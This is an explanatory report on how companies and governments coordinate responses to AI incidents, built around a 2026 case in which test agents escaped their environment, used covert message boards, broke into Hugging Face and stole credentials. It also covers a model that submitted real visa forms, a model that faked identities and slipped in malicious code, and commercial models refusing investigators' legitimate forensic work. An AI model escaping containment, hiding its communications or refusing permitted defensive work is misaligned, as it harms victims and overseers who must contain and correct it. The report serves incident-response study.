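# Coordinating Companies and Governments in the Response to an AI Incident

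## AI incidents and who responds to them

An AI incident is an event in which developing, testing or using an AI system causes harm or breaches the limits set for it. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency NIST, lists incidents as varied as stolen models, poisoned training data, chatbots that encourage a user's delusions, state hackers working through ordinary customer accounts, and failures in critical infrastructure.

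The organisation that notices an AI incident often cannot stop it. The evidence and the power to act may be divided among the company that trained the model, the business that built a product on it, the cloud provider whose machines it runs on, the people harmed and governments in different countries. In a coordinated response, these parties share their evidence and act together while the incident is still going on.

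### Control incidents, attacks and misuse

Many of the incidents of 2026 involved AI agents, which are systems built around an AI model that can take actions by themselves, such as running code or submitting a web form, in pursuit of a goal someone gave them. When an agent does damage, responders need to know early whether anyone told it to. The US government's definitions turn on that point. They appear in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), ten voluntary practices that the standards agency published in October with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. (The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, which has been the US federal term for AI since that autumn.)

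The agencies define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the task or secure human oversight. These limits can be explicit or implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the company. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker ordered it. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies class the action as instructed, so it does not count as the primary cause of a control incident.

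A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. For example, an open internet connection in a supposedly sealed test environment is a near-miss if an engineer discovers it before any agent has used it.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a small case that fits the definition of a control incident. The AI company Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. In May and August 2026, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. No attacker was involved, and nobody had asked the model to submit the real form. It is debatable whether 20 incomplete applications are "significant",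 and the agencies have left severity scores to future work.

In a cyberattack on an AI system, the AI is the target. In April 2026 unauthorised users got into Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners for defensive security work. The model itself did not misbehave. According to Fortune (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, one member of the group was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and the group used leaked knowledge of the company's past practices to guess where the model was. Fortune also reported that the group still had access, but Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, relays Anthropic's statement that it had revoked the group's access.

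In cases of misuse, the agent does what a person tells it to, and the person means harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator, probably working for Russian state espionage, who targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operator had Claude, Anthropic's model, rebuild malware each time a security product detected it. Anthropic disrupted the activity and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where it thought that appropriate.

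The response depends on the type of incident. After an intrusion or misuse, there is a person to find, who may move to another provider. A control incident leaves nobody outside the developer to pursue. The developer has the best evidence but is also the source of the problem, so everyone else has a reason to want an independent review.

The categories overlap, and the victim may not be able to tell which one applies. An agent that breaks into another company's servers causes a control incident for its developer and a cybersecurity incident for the company it enters. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attacker using an unknown model, and five days later OpenAI (2026) identified the agents as its own models under test. A response that depended on first classifying the incident correctly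 would have started too late.

### Sharing, reporting and response

People who discuss AI incidents often use "sharing", "reporting" and "response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three terms. The Forum is an industry body of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Its members in May 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

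Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among organisations, not tied to one event. For example, a developer might warn its rivals about a new way to get past a model's safeguards. Knowledge flows in several directions, and the arrangement depends on trust because companies will withhold information if they think sharing it could lead to a penalty or a lawsuit.

Incident reporting is formal, one-way notice of a qualifying event from a company to a designated authority, usually required by law. Incident response is the work of stopping an incident, limiting its harm and restoring safe operation. It happens in real time, often before anyone understands the cause.

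The Forum would leave most near-misses to voluntary sharing, arguing that a flood of minor reports hides the serious ones. This concern is fair, but it comes from the companies that would have to write the reports. Near-misses are also some of the earliest evidence that a developer's controls are weak. If developers share near-misses only with each other, a regulator may not learn of the weakness until it has caused damage.

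Reporting an AI incident does not by itself stop it. An agent with a stolen password can keep using it until the account's owner revokes it or the agent's operator shuts the agent down. If the official who reads the report has no staff to investigate, no authority to order a shutdown and no phone number for the account's owner, the incident continues. The Future Society, a policy organisation, counts three jurisdictions that require AI incident reports (California, New York and the European Union) and notes that the United States has no federal plan for responding when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly remedy any harm, which still leaves the remedy to the developer.

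The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced on 23 July 2026, would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. The bill's reporting duty is much narrower. According to the article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it covers only a short list of grave events that happen outside structured testing. The visa applications and the Hugging Face break-in both happened during tests.

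### What each responder can see and do

A responder is any organisation that acts to detect, stop, repair or investigate an incident. Most responders see only their own part of the incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes how developers and deployers (the businesses that use a model in a product or service) check the operational data they can access for failures, while users, auditors, researchers and public incident databases reveal cases that developers and deployers miss.

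Outside evaluators see different things depending on their role. Some run the tests themselves, so they know their own test environment and which clients used it. One is Irregular, the security firm covered in Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026). Others come in afterwards and see what the developer shows them. The Hugging Face break-in led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) notes that the investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, that OpenAI could redact non-public information and influenced what the final text emphasised, and that the richest data remains sealed.

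The table gives the usual position of each responder. Regulators' powers differ from law to law, so their row is the roughest.

| Responder | Can see | Can do | Cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its models' transcripts, its own logs, activity on its customers' accounts | Suspend a model it hosts, close accounts, change safeguards | Inspect or repair a victim's systems; call back a model that others have already downloaded |
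| Deployer | What users asked for and what the agent did inside the product | Switch off the feature, withdraw the agent's permissions | Change the underlying model; see the same fault at other deployers |
| Cloud and software suppliers | Activity on their machines and accounts, flaws in their code | Isolate machines, close accounts, issue a fix | Learn from traffic alone what instructions an agent had; install the fix for every customer |
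| Affected party | The intruder's actions in its own systems, its own losses | Close the hole, revoke credentials, rebuild, call the police | Identify the model with confidence; stop the agent elsewhere |
| Outside evaluator | The tests it runs, or the records a developer opens to it | Halt its own tests, analyse behaviour, publish within agreed terms | Compel access; order a shutdown |
| National regulator | Reports that the law requires, and public complaints | Demand information and penalise breaches where the law allows | Repair systems; act on an event that nobody reported |
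| Cybersecurity agency | Reports from many victims, intelligence from partners | Warn likely targets, give technical help | See inside a developer without its cooperation; enforce voluntary advice |
| Foreign government | Harm on its own territory, findings of its own testers | Protect its own networks, investigate under its own law | In most cases, seize evidence or switch off a model abroad |

One organisation can fit several of these rows. Amazon, Google and Microsoft train models and also rent out computing power. A government can also be operating the agent that causes an incident. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models. Martin reports that during one of its tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 posed as people who did not exist, slipped harmful code into a working software project and tried to trick its developers with phishing emails.

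### Why separate responses fall short

The Irregular case shows how hard it can be to establish the extent of an incident when the evidence is split among companies. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each compromised real computer systems during tests that Irregular ran, and the firm traced all of the compromises to "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Anthropic found those involving its own models by reviewing its test transcripts. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, urged other laboratories to do the same. But Anthropic's transcripts could not show whether a fourth company's model had compromised systems through the same issue. Irregular was the party best placed to know, and on 7 August its spokesperson declined to tell Martin whether other clients were affected.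 Irregular may have told those clients privately, but potential victims who had no contract with the firm had no way to find out.

Powers are split in much the same way. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could deactivate its prototype model, but Hugging Face had to revoke the stolen credentials and a software vendor had to patch the flaw that had let the agents reach the internet. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for AI security work, recommends that developers, platform providers and deployers settle in advance how they hand an incident over to one another, and that someone have clear authority to take disruptive steps such as disabling an application. The handover matters because authority inside one company does not extend to the others.

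Responders who act separately can also hinder each other. Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Each side's conduct was sensible by itself. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that organisations perfecting their response plans in isolation may duplicate work, adopt incompatible procedures or leave gaps that nobody covers. This claim is plausible but thinly supported, since the work Mengesha cites for it is a study of contagion in financial networks. There is little documentation so far of duplicated effort in AI incidents.

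Mengesha's argument about money is stronger. An organisation that prepares for a joint response pays for the preparation, but everyone the next incident would have hurt shares the benefits. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cloud provider could keep an emergency team on standby for $10 million a year, and that the team would save the provider and four other organisations $4 million each. The team would save the five $20 million in total, but the provider would spend $10 million to save itself $4 million, so it does not hire the team. The same problem is more severe for a company that suspends a model while competitors keep theirs running.

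Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Mengesha points to experiments in which players had to pool money to avert a climate catastrophe. When they did not know where the dangerous threshold lay, contributions fell sharply, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. AI companies do not know where their thresholds lie either. They also have a reason to keep quiet about their plans, because vagueness preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

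Coordination means that each responder adjusts its decisions to what the others know, can do and intend. A victim might wait an hour before wiping a server so that the developer can copy the evidence. A developer might tell a cloud provider which accounts its agent used before the provider starts closing accounts at random. Neither example requires anyone to be in command, but each party has to know whom to call and roughly what to expect.

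Mengesha proposes building on this with a public registry. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Their procedures would need to be compatible but not identical, and a few willing parties could start without waiting for a global agreement. Mengesha concedes that organisations might file plans they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out, and that a full registry could create false confidence.

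Simon, who works in security at Microsoft and has studied communication in disasters, asks for more: a designated coordinating authority, preserved and shared evidence, and defined terms for giving independent investigators access to it. But Simon's model is a procedure that independent responders write by consensus, as Israeli and Jordanian emergency workers did for a simulated earthquake, so the two proposals are closer than they first look. They differ on what to do when adjustment fails. If a victim wants a server wiped tonight and an investigator wants it left untouched, exchanging plans will not resolve the conflict, and someone needs the authority to decide.

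## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, and how to measure a response

For a week in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated a break-in while neither it nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Both companies later published timelines precise enough to show how long each step of the response took.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Agents that were stuck on the test escaped their sealed environment through an internal service that supplied them with software packages, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers.

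### The timeline

The OpenAI entries in the table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, released on 26 August. The Hugging Face entries draw on that report, on the company's disclosure of 16 July and on Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a reconstruction dated 27 July. Security writer Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the reconstruction at length, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises it. Times are in UTC.

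| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet against the rules. Around this time one team notices forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board | Agents use customers' exposed access tokens to create a repository. OpenAI has no evidence of a link to the July break-in |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags network scanning. On-call staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the run need not stop | |
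| 5 July | After an outage of the package service, responders open a security incident at 19:50 | |
| 6 July | The rebuilt service comes online at 01:16. OpenAI tells the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw | |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests restart | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again at 00:06 | |
| 11 July | | The first secrets leak at 04:38. Agents run their own commands from 16:07 |
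| 13 July | Agents turn back to OpenAI's own network | The security team cuts network access. The agents' last action comes at 14:14 |
| 16 July | | The company discloses the break-in, attacker unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | |
| 19 July | An alert arrives at 12:03. Responders begin stopping test runs at 17:37 | |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials and get in touch | Staff reply that they have already replaced two of them. The companies make the link |
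| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models in stages | The company publishes its reconstruction on 27 July |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | |

The sources disagree on some dates. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the blog post that accompanied the technical report, lists the rebuild under 8 July instead of 6 July, which may only mean that the work was finished by then. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does. The calculations below follow the technical report because it gives most times to the minute.

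The start of the attack depends on which event is counted. Hugging Face counts from 02:28 on 9 July, when the agents were setting up a base on a machine that belonged to neither company. The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems only on 11 July. Sources also differ on when the agents took over the outside machine. Agents were running commands there with full privileges from 04:01 on 9 July, according to noze's account of the reconstruction, while OpenAI dates the first command to 08:30.

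More importantly, the accounts differ on who detected the attack. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The technical report supports only the narrower claim that an alert on 19 July was triggered by agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the report treats as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. OpenAI's alarms did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, and the company learned of the connection from Hugging Face's answer on 20 July.

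Much of this chronology relies on OpenAI's own account. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it was working for OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their independent investigation did not cover the warnings in May and June or the discovery on 20 July.

### Four measures of a response

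Four intervals cover the course of a response from the first hint of trouble to the end of the danger. They start and stop at five events:

- **First signal:** someone in the organisation sees something that later turns out to belong to the incident.
- **Recognition:** the organisation treats the event as an incident and assigns people to it.
- **Notice:** the organisation first warns an outsider who could be harmed or could help.
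- **Attribution:** responders establish whose system was responsible.
- **Containment:** the system can no longer continue or spread the harm.

The table applies them to both companies, counting in calendar days except where the sources allow better.

| Measure | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| First signal to recognition | 40 days (26 May to 5 July), or 54 days if recognition came on 19 July | About 2.4 days, from the first leak to the agents' last action |
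| Recognition to notice | 1 day to JFrog (5 to 6 July); 1 day to Hugging Face (19 to 20 July) | 3 days (13 to 16 July) |
| Notice to attribution | Same day (20 July) | 4 days (16 to 20 July) |
| Attribution to containment | 3 days for the known models in the family (23 July), 9 days for the last version found (29 July) | Minus 7 days (contained on 13 July) |

OpenAI's recognition of the incident can be dated to either 5 July or 19 July. The company opened an incident on 5 July but misjudged what kind it was. Its responders saw that agents had taken over the package service and repaired the service, but they did not treat the agents' continuing search for a way out as the incident until 19 July. Anyone who quotes a recognition time should therefore say what the organisation had recognised.

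Containment is just as hard to date, because OpenAI shut the models down in stages. It began stopping the runs of the hacking test on 19 July, a day before anyone connected them with Hugging Face, and had blocked new runs by 20 July. But the same family of models was still running on other work. OpenAI reported that those workloads were shut down by 23 July. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down one more version that it had since identified. A victim mostly cares about the first of these dates, but a regulator needs the last to know whether the danger is over.

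Hugging Face's negative number is good news because it shows that a victim can act before attribution. The company locked the agents out of its systems a week before it knew whose they were, although a victim cannot stop the agents from going elsewhere.

These measures are flawed for comparing companies. A developer that monitors its agents closely will record early signals, so its first interval will look longer than that of a developer that monitors nothing and has no signal until the victim contacts it. Measuring from the start of the harm avoids this problem because the starting point doesn't depend on when anyone noticed. The interval from the breach of Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July to attribution on 20 July was nine days.

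### The warnings inside OpenAI

In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, one OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet when they should not have. Another warning came on 27 June, when the monitoring tool flagged network scanning. The on-call staff worked out that agents in the hacking test were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into the network, but still advised that the run could continue.

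By 4 July the agents' traffic had knocked out the service. Responders opened an incident the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control. The responders took the service offline, preserved its storage for analysis and revoked the agents' credentials. According to OpenAI, the response leaders did not know about the message board or understand why communication among the agents mattered. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the messages, and the tests restarted on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day, and they had a new message board by that afternoon.

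OpenAI says this kind of behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that the expertise to recognise it is spread across several specialist teams. This explanation is plausible for the warning in May. A researcher who sees an agent cheating on a task may think of it as a familiar training problem, while a security engineer who sees a compromised server thinks about patching it. The explanation fits 27 June less well, because the responders that day had both the message board and the network activity in front of them and judged neither serious enough to stop a test.

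Commentators disagree about what to blame. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) blames the response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly describes a company that missed several warnings and failed to act on them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's own conclusion that alignment, meaning the effort to make models act as their developers intend, had failed as much as security had. Better-behaved models might have prevented the incident, but the first explanation is more useful to someone organising a response because OpenAI had people who could have stopped the incident even with its existing models.

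OpenAI has conceded that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who may pause a run, notify affected parties or approve a restart. Its monitoring systems now page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects these staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

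The events of 19 July give a rough idea of how much this rule could help. OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the first alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, starting at about 14:43, and took control of an underlying machine at 15:59. OpenAI aims to send a notification within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Even if the notification had taken the full half hour and the responders had then taken theirs, the pause would have come at 13:03, well before either event.

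The rule also changes what on-call staff have to decide. On 27 June they asked whether the activity was bad enough to stop the run. Under the new rule they would have had to show that the alert was mistaken, and it was not. But the rule covers only alerts that OpenAI rates most severe, and someone who thought network scanning was tolerable in June might have given it a lower rating.

OpenAI also says its current monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Those monitors did not run on the tests in question. The estimate may be somewhat too favourable, because OpenAI used hindsight in its review to make its monitoring better at catching this type of behaviour.

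### Two investigations of one break-in

The agents came from a developer's internal test. Hugging Face had not identified the model when it disclosed the incident on 16 July, and it wrongly suggested that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Nobody at either company knew then that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack.

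Two days later OpenAI received its own alert, and by its account nothing at that point suggested a connection. Its investigators then found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside storage account that the agents had been using. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attacker in its own incident took them. It added that its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

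This is a documented example of the duplicated work that Mengesha warned about, but the duplication took little effort, and the redundant request solved the case. The outcome also depended on luck, because the two investigations might have continued side by side for longer if the agents had kept the credentials somewhere OpenAI did not think to look.

The server name was a clue that meant much more to OpenAI than to anyone else, which makes it the most interesting detail for designing a better procedure. If Hugging Face had found it by 17 July, and the two security teams had compared their evidence when OpenAI called about its data, they could have made the link three days sooner.

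A delay in attribution gives people time to make dangerous guesses about the source of an incident. Schneier thinks that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. Before 20 July, the victim had no way to rule out that it had come from one.

Even after the companies began working together, their public accounts differed slightly. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, notes that Hugging Face's reconstruction described the package service only in general terms and that OpenAI named the product, JFrog's Artifactory, a day later. The two companies' reporting also put the reputation of a third company, the cloud provider Modal, at stake. Hugging Face had to amend its text to make clear that the agents had not compromised Modal's infrastructure but had taken over an unsecured application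 that one of Modal's customers was running there.

### Commercial models that refused to help

Hugging Face's investigators needed AI to read the evidence because there was too much for people to read in time. This work required submitting the attacker's actual commands and malicious code to a model. The investigators first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not name the models at first, but Forlini reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

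The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. This also meant that the attack data, including the stolen credentials in it, did not have to leave the company.

The refused work was needed to identify the stolen credentials, because a victim can only cancel those it knows about. The agents had encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets that investigators found once they could reproduce the agents' encoding. A company without its own hardware, or without staff who could set up an open-weight model during an emergency, might have left most of the stolen credentials working.

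It is hard to say how much the refusals delayed the analysis. Hugging Face says it used AI to finish in hours what would usually take days, so the delay was probably modest in this case. The company also had unusual advantages because its business is hosting AI models.

The safeguards had some justification, because a model that accepted every claim to be an incident responder would be easy to fool. But Hugging Face had no way to prove its identity to a provider during the emergency. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing a model that can run in-house before an incident happens.

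### What worked

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. It uses language models to sort security alerts, and says it found the compromise by correlating several signals. According to noze's account of the later reconstruction, several layers of the company's defences raised alerts during the attack, but the company did not connect them or raise their priority as it should have. Both accounts can be true if the correlation worked but came late. The agents did most of their damage on the weekend of 11 and 12 July, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

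Once Hugging Face understood the problem, it quickly cut off the agents' access, closed the flaws they had used, replaced credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. While doing this, its team retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside machine that had served as their base. Investigators used these logs to match what the agents had tried with what Hugging Face's own systems had recorded. They recovered about 17,600 actions and could say with some confidence what the agents had taken. The only customer content taken was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the hacking test and a related test.

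Preserving evidence also helped OpenAI. During its clean-up, it saved files from the agents' storage account, including the Hugging Face credentials. It then took one day to identify itself publicly, although the date it had made the connection became public only in August. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) describes growing pressure for a fuller account three days after the first announcement. The technical report came out 36 days after that announcement.

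### Which delays a shared channel could have cut

If the security teams of the large AI companies had had a private channel for asking each other about unexplained incidents, it could have helped only while one company had information that another needed but didn't have.

From late May to 8 July, all the information was inside OpenAI. The late-May team and the on-call staff knew things that the leaders of the July response did not, and no arrangement with other companies would have passed that information to those leaders. From 8 July, the agents were on the internet again without OpenAI's knowledge. Hugging Face could not have told OpenAI about the break-in until it had detected the break-in, which it did by 13 July.

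That leaves the seven days from 13 to 20 July. Hugging Face disclosed nothing for the first three, and the companies took four more to make the link. Attribution came 55 days after the first warning, so a shared channel could have saved at most those seven days, or about an eighth of the total. The rest of the delay occurred within individual companies, nearly all of it at OpenAI.

Those seven days still mattered, though mainly to OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face had ended by then, but OpenAI's agents were still running and moving deeper into OpenAI's own network. If Hugging Face had found the server name and the storage account by 13 July, a message that day listing them and asking whether anyone recognised them might have spared OpenAI the events of 19 July. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI said that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. The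 owners of those accounts could have heard about it earlier too.

Hugging Face might have hesitated to send such a message because it would have been telling other companies about a break-in it had barely begun to understand. And if the attacker had been a criminal with a downloaded model, no developer could have answered. But the message would have taken little effort, and OpenAI had shown that it could give this sort of notice quickly. It told JFrog about the flaw in the package service one day after opening the incident on 5 July. Reporting a software flaw to its maker is routine in cybersecurity, but OpenAI had no comparable routine for warning anyone that its agents kept getting out.

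## Deciding whether an incident needs a joint response

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began writing rules on which agent behaviour its staff must escalate inside the company. Organisations need a similar rule for when an incident that one of them is handling requires a joint response. This condition, agreed in advance, is called an escalation threshold.

Whoever is on duty has to be able to apply the threshold with partial logs, little time and often no idea yet what caused the event. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a condition that would be hard to apply. One kind of serious incident under the EU's AI Act is an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". To check an event against that, an engineer would first need a list of the obligations and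 a ruling on what infringes each one. "An agent has used a password nobody gave it" is a much cruder condition, but an engineer can check it at any hour.

An alert must go out while other organisations can still help, but if alerts go out too often, those organisations will stop reading them.

### Possible grounds for escalation

| Ground | What the person on duty checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
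| Severity | Has anyone been hurt, or has an important service stopped? | The harm may appear only when it is too late to prevent |
| Spread | Has the event reached a second organisation or country, or could it? | A developer cannot see into victims' systems |
| Speed | Is the event growing faster than responders can contain it? | Early growth rates are unreliable |
| Novelty | Is this behaviour unusual or unexpected? | Staff get used to odd behaviour, and much of it is harmless |
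| Reversibility | Can responders regain control and restore what was lost? | Some damage takes months to show |
| Capacity | Does stopping the event require someone else's systems or powers? | Organisations tend to overrate what they can handle alone |
| Pattern | Do earlier small events share the same cause? | Someone has to hold the records of all of them |

The most direct reason for a joint response is that the company can't end the incident alone. A company may be able to end a severe incident by itself but need help with a mild one because only an outsider can close the account that the agent is using. European governments already treat limited capacity as one reason to respond jointly to cyberattacks. Their crisis network, EU-CyCLONe, activates when an incident exceeds one member state's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two member states.

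### The International Health Regulations

In November 2002, people in Guangdong, China, began falling ill with a new kind of pneumonia, later named SARS. International rules then required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. Later that month, a doctor from Guangdong infected other guests at a Hong Kong hotel, and they carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. SARS killed 774 people among about 8,100 known cases.

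Governments had been discussing better rules since 1995, and SARS gave them a reason to finish. They adopted the revised International Health Regulations in May 2005, and the new rules took effect in June 2007. A national office now answers four questions about a worrying event:

1. Is its impact on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
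4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If any two answers are "yes", the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. It must also report even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS, regardless of the answers. The office doesn't need to know the cause of an event before reporting it. An outbreak that is unusual and might spread meets the two-answer threshold before anyone knows how deadly it is, so the rule would have covered SARS in its first weeks.

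The threshold for notifying the WHO is low, and notification does not by itself raise a public alarm. The threshold is higher for a "public health emergency of international concern", which the WHO's director-general declares after consulting a committee of outside experts. Directors-general declared eight of these emergencies between 2009 and 2024: one each for H1N1 influenza, polio, Zika and COVID-19, and two each for Ebola and mpox.

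Most criticism has been about the WHO's declaration of an emergency. The WHO learned of the West African Ebola outbreak in March 2014 but declared an emergency only on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. In January 2020 its expert committee on COVID-19 met for two days and split over whether to recommend a declaration. The committee complained that the choice was too binary and suggested an intermediate level of alert. The WHO declared an emergency a week later, on 30 January, but many governments did little until March, when it began calling the outbreak a pandemic, a term with no legal force under the International Health Regulations.

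Governments amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. The amendments created a "pandemic emergency", a level above the existing declaration, although the committee had wanted a level below that declaration.

The number of emergency levels seems to matter less than whether responders have agreed what each one obliges them to do. In 2018 the Inter-Agency Standing Committee, which coordinates humanitarian agencies, replaced its three emergency levels with a single decision on whether to scale up. Deciding to scale up brings faster funding, senior staff and central coordination. By contrast, the health emergency declaration of January 2020 left each government to decide what to do, and an intermediate alert would probably have had the same problem.

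### A 2026 proposal for AI incidents

Gomez and colleagues designed criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination. They started with 27 candidates, drawn from AI law, incident databases and other fields, and kept eight. Assessors work through these in order and reach one of three results: "escalate" (mobilise an international response), "alert" (pass on information or offer help) or "discard".

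1. **Cause.** Assessors check whether AI was involved in causing the event. If the evidence is weak, they keep the incident in the process while they look for more.
2. **Scope.** The proposal excludes no field, not even military AI.
3. **Immediate triggers.** Assessors escalate at once in three situations: a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has stolen a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment; or the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down the system.
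4. **Pattern.** If a recent event had the same root cause, assessors add the harms together.
5. **Severity.** They escalate if any one category of harm reaches level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale.
6. **Spread.** They escalate if harm has occurred in two or more jurisdictions. They also escalate if it is still spreading across borders and is either irreversible or impossible to contain without action abroad. Other harm that is spreading across borders leads to an alert.
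7. **Permanent harm.** They escalate if the incident is over but has left irreversible damage with consequences in other countries.
8. **Near-misses.** They send an alert if the event could have reached level 4 and the same flaw could affect other developers or countries.

The immediate triggers are the proposal's best feature. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) explains that there is little time to intervene in these cases and that nobody sees the whole path from the first event to the harm. Under California's AI law, by contrast, the theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only once it has led to death or injury, and the developer who discovers the theft may never hear about that harm.

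To judge reversibility, assessors ask whether someone can halt the harmful process, whether the responsible organisation can regain control, whether engineers can restore the technical system, and whether society can recover. For each of these four layers, they estimate the share of the original state that cannot be recovered, from 0 to 1. If control is permanently lost, they automatically score the technical and societal layers as 1.

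The first estimate of an incident's severity should be the worst case that fits the evidence. Gomez and colleagues take this rule from environmental economics. Keeping options open is valuable when an action can't be undone and better information is coming. Responders can downgrade an incident later, but if their first estimate is too low, they may lose the chance to prevent the damage.

The team tested the criteria by working through ten documented incidents and variations on them. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. One they escalated was the case of state-sponsored hackers who used Claude against critical infrastructure in several countries. An exposed database with about 1.5 million access tokens for AI agents led only to an alert, because security researchers found and reported it before the exposure did much damage.

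The tests were useful mainly for finding faults. The team discarded reports about the Israeli military's AI targeting systems because the systems were military, although the second criterion doesn't exclude any field. The severity criterion also worked badly for psychological harm. Neither a wave of sexual deepfakes nor the mental-health effects of chatbots reached level 4 in any category, so the team escalated both because they had spread across borders. Elsewhere, however, the paper credits the severity criterion with catching the deepfakes.

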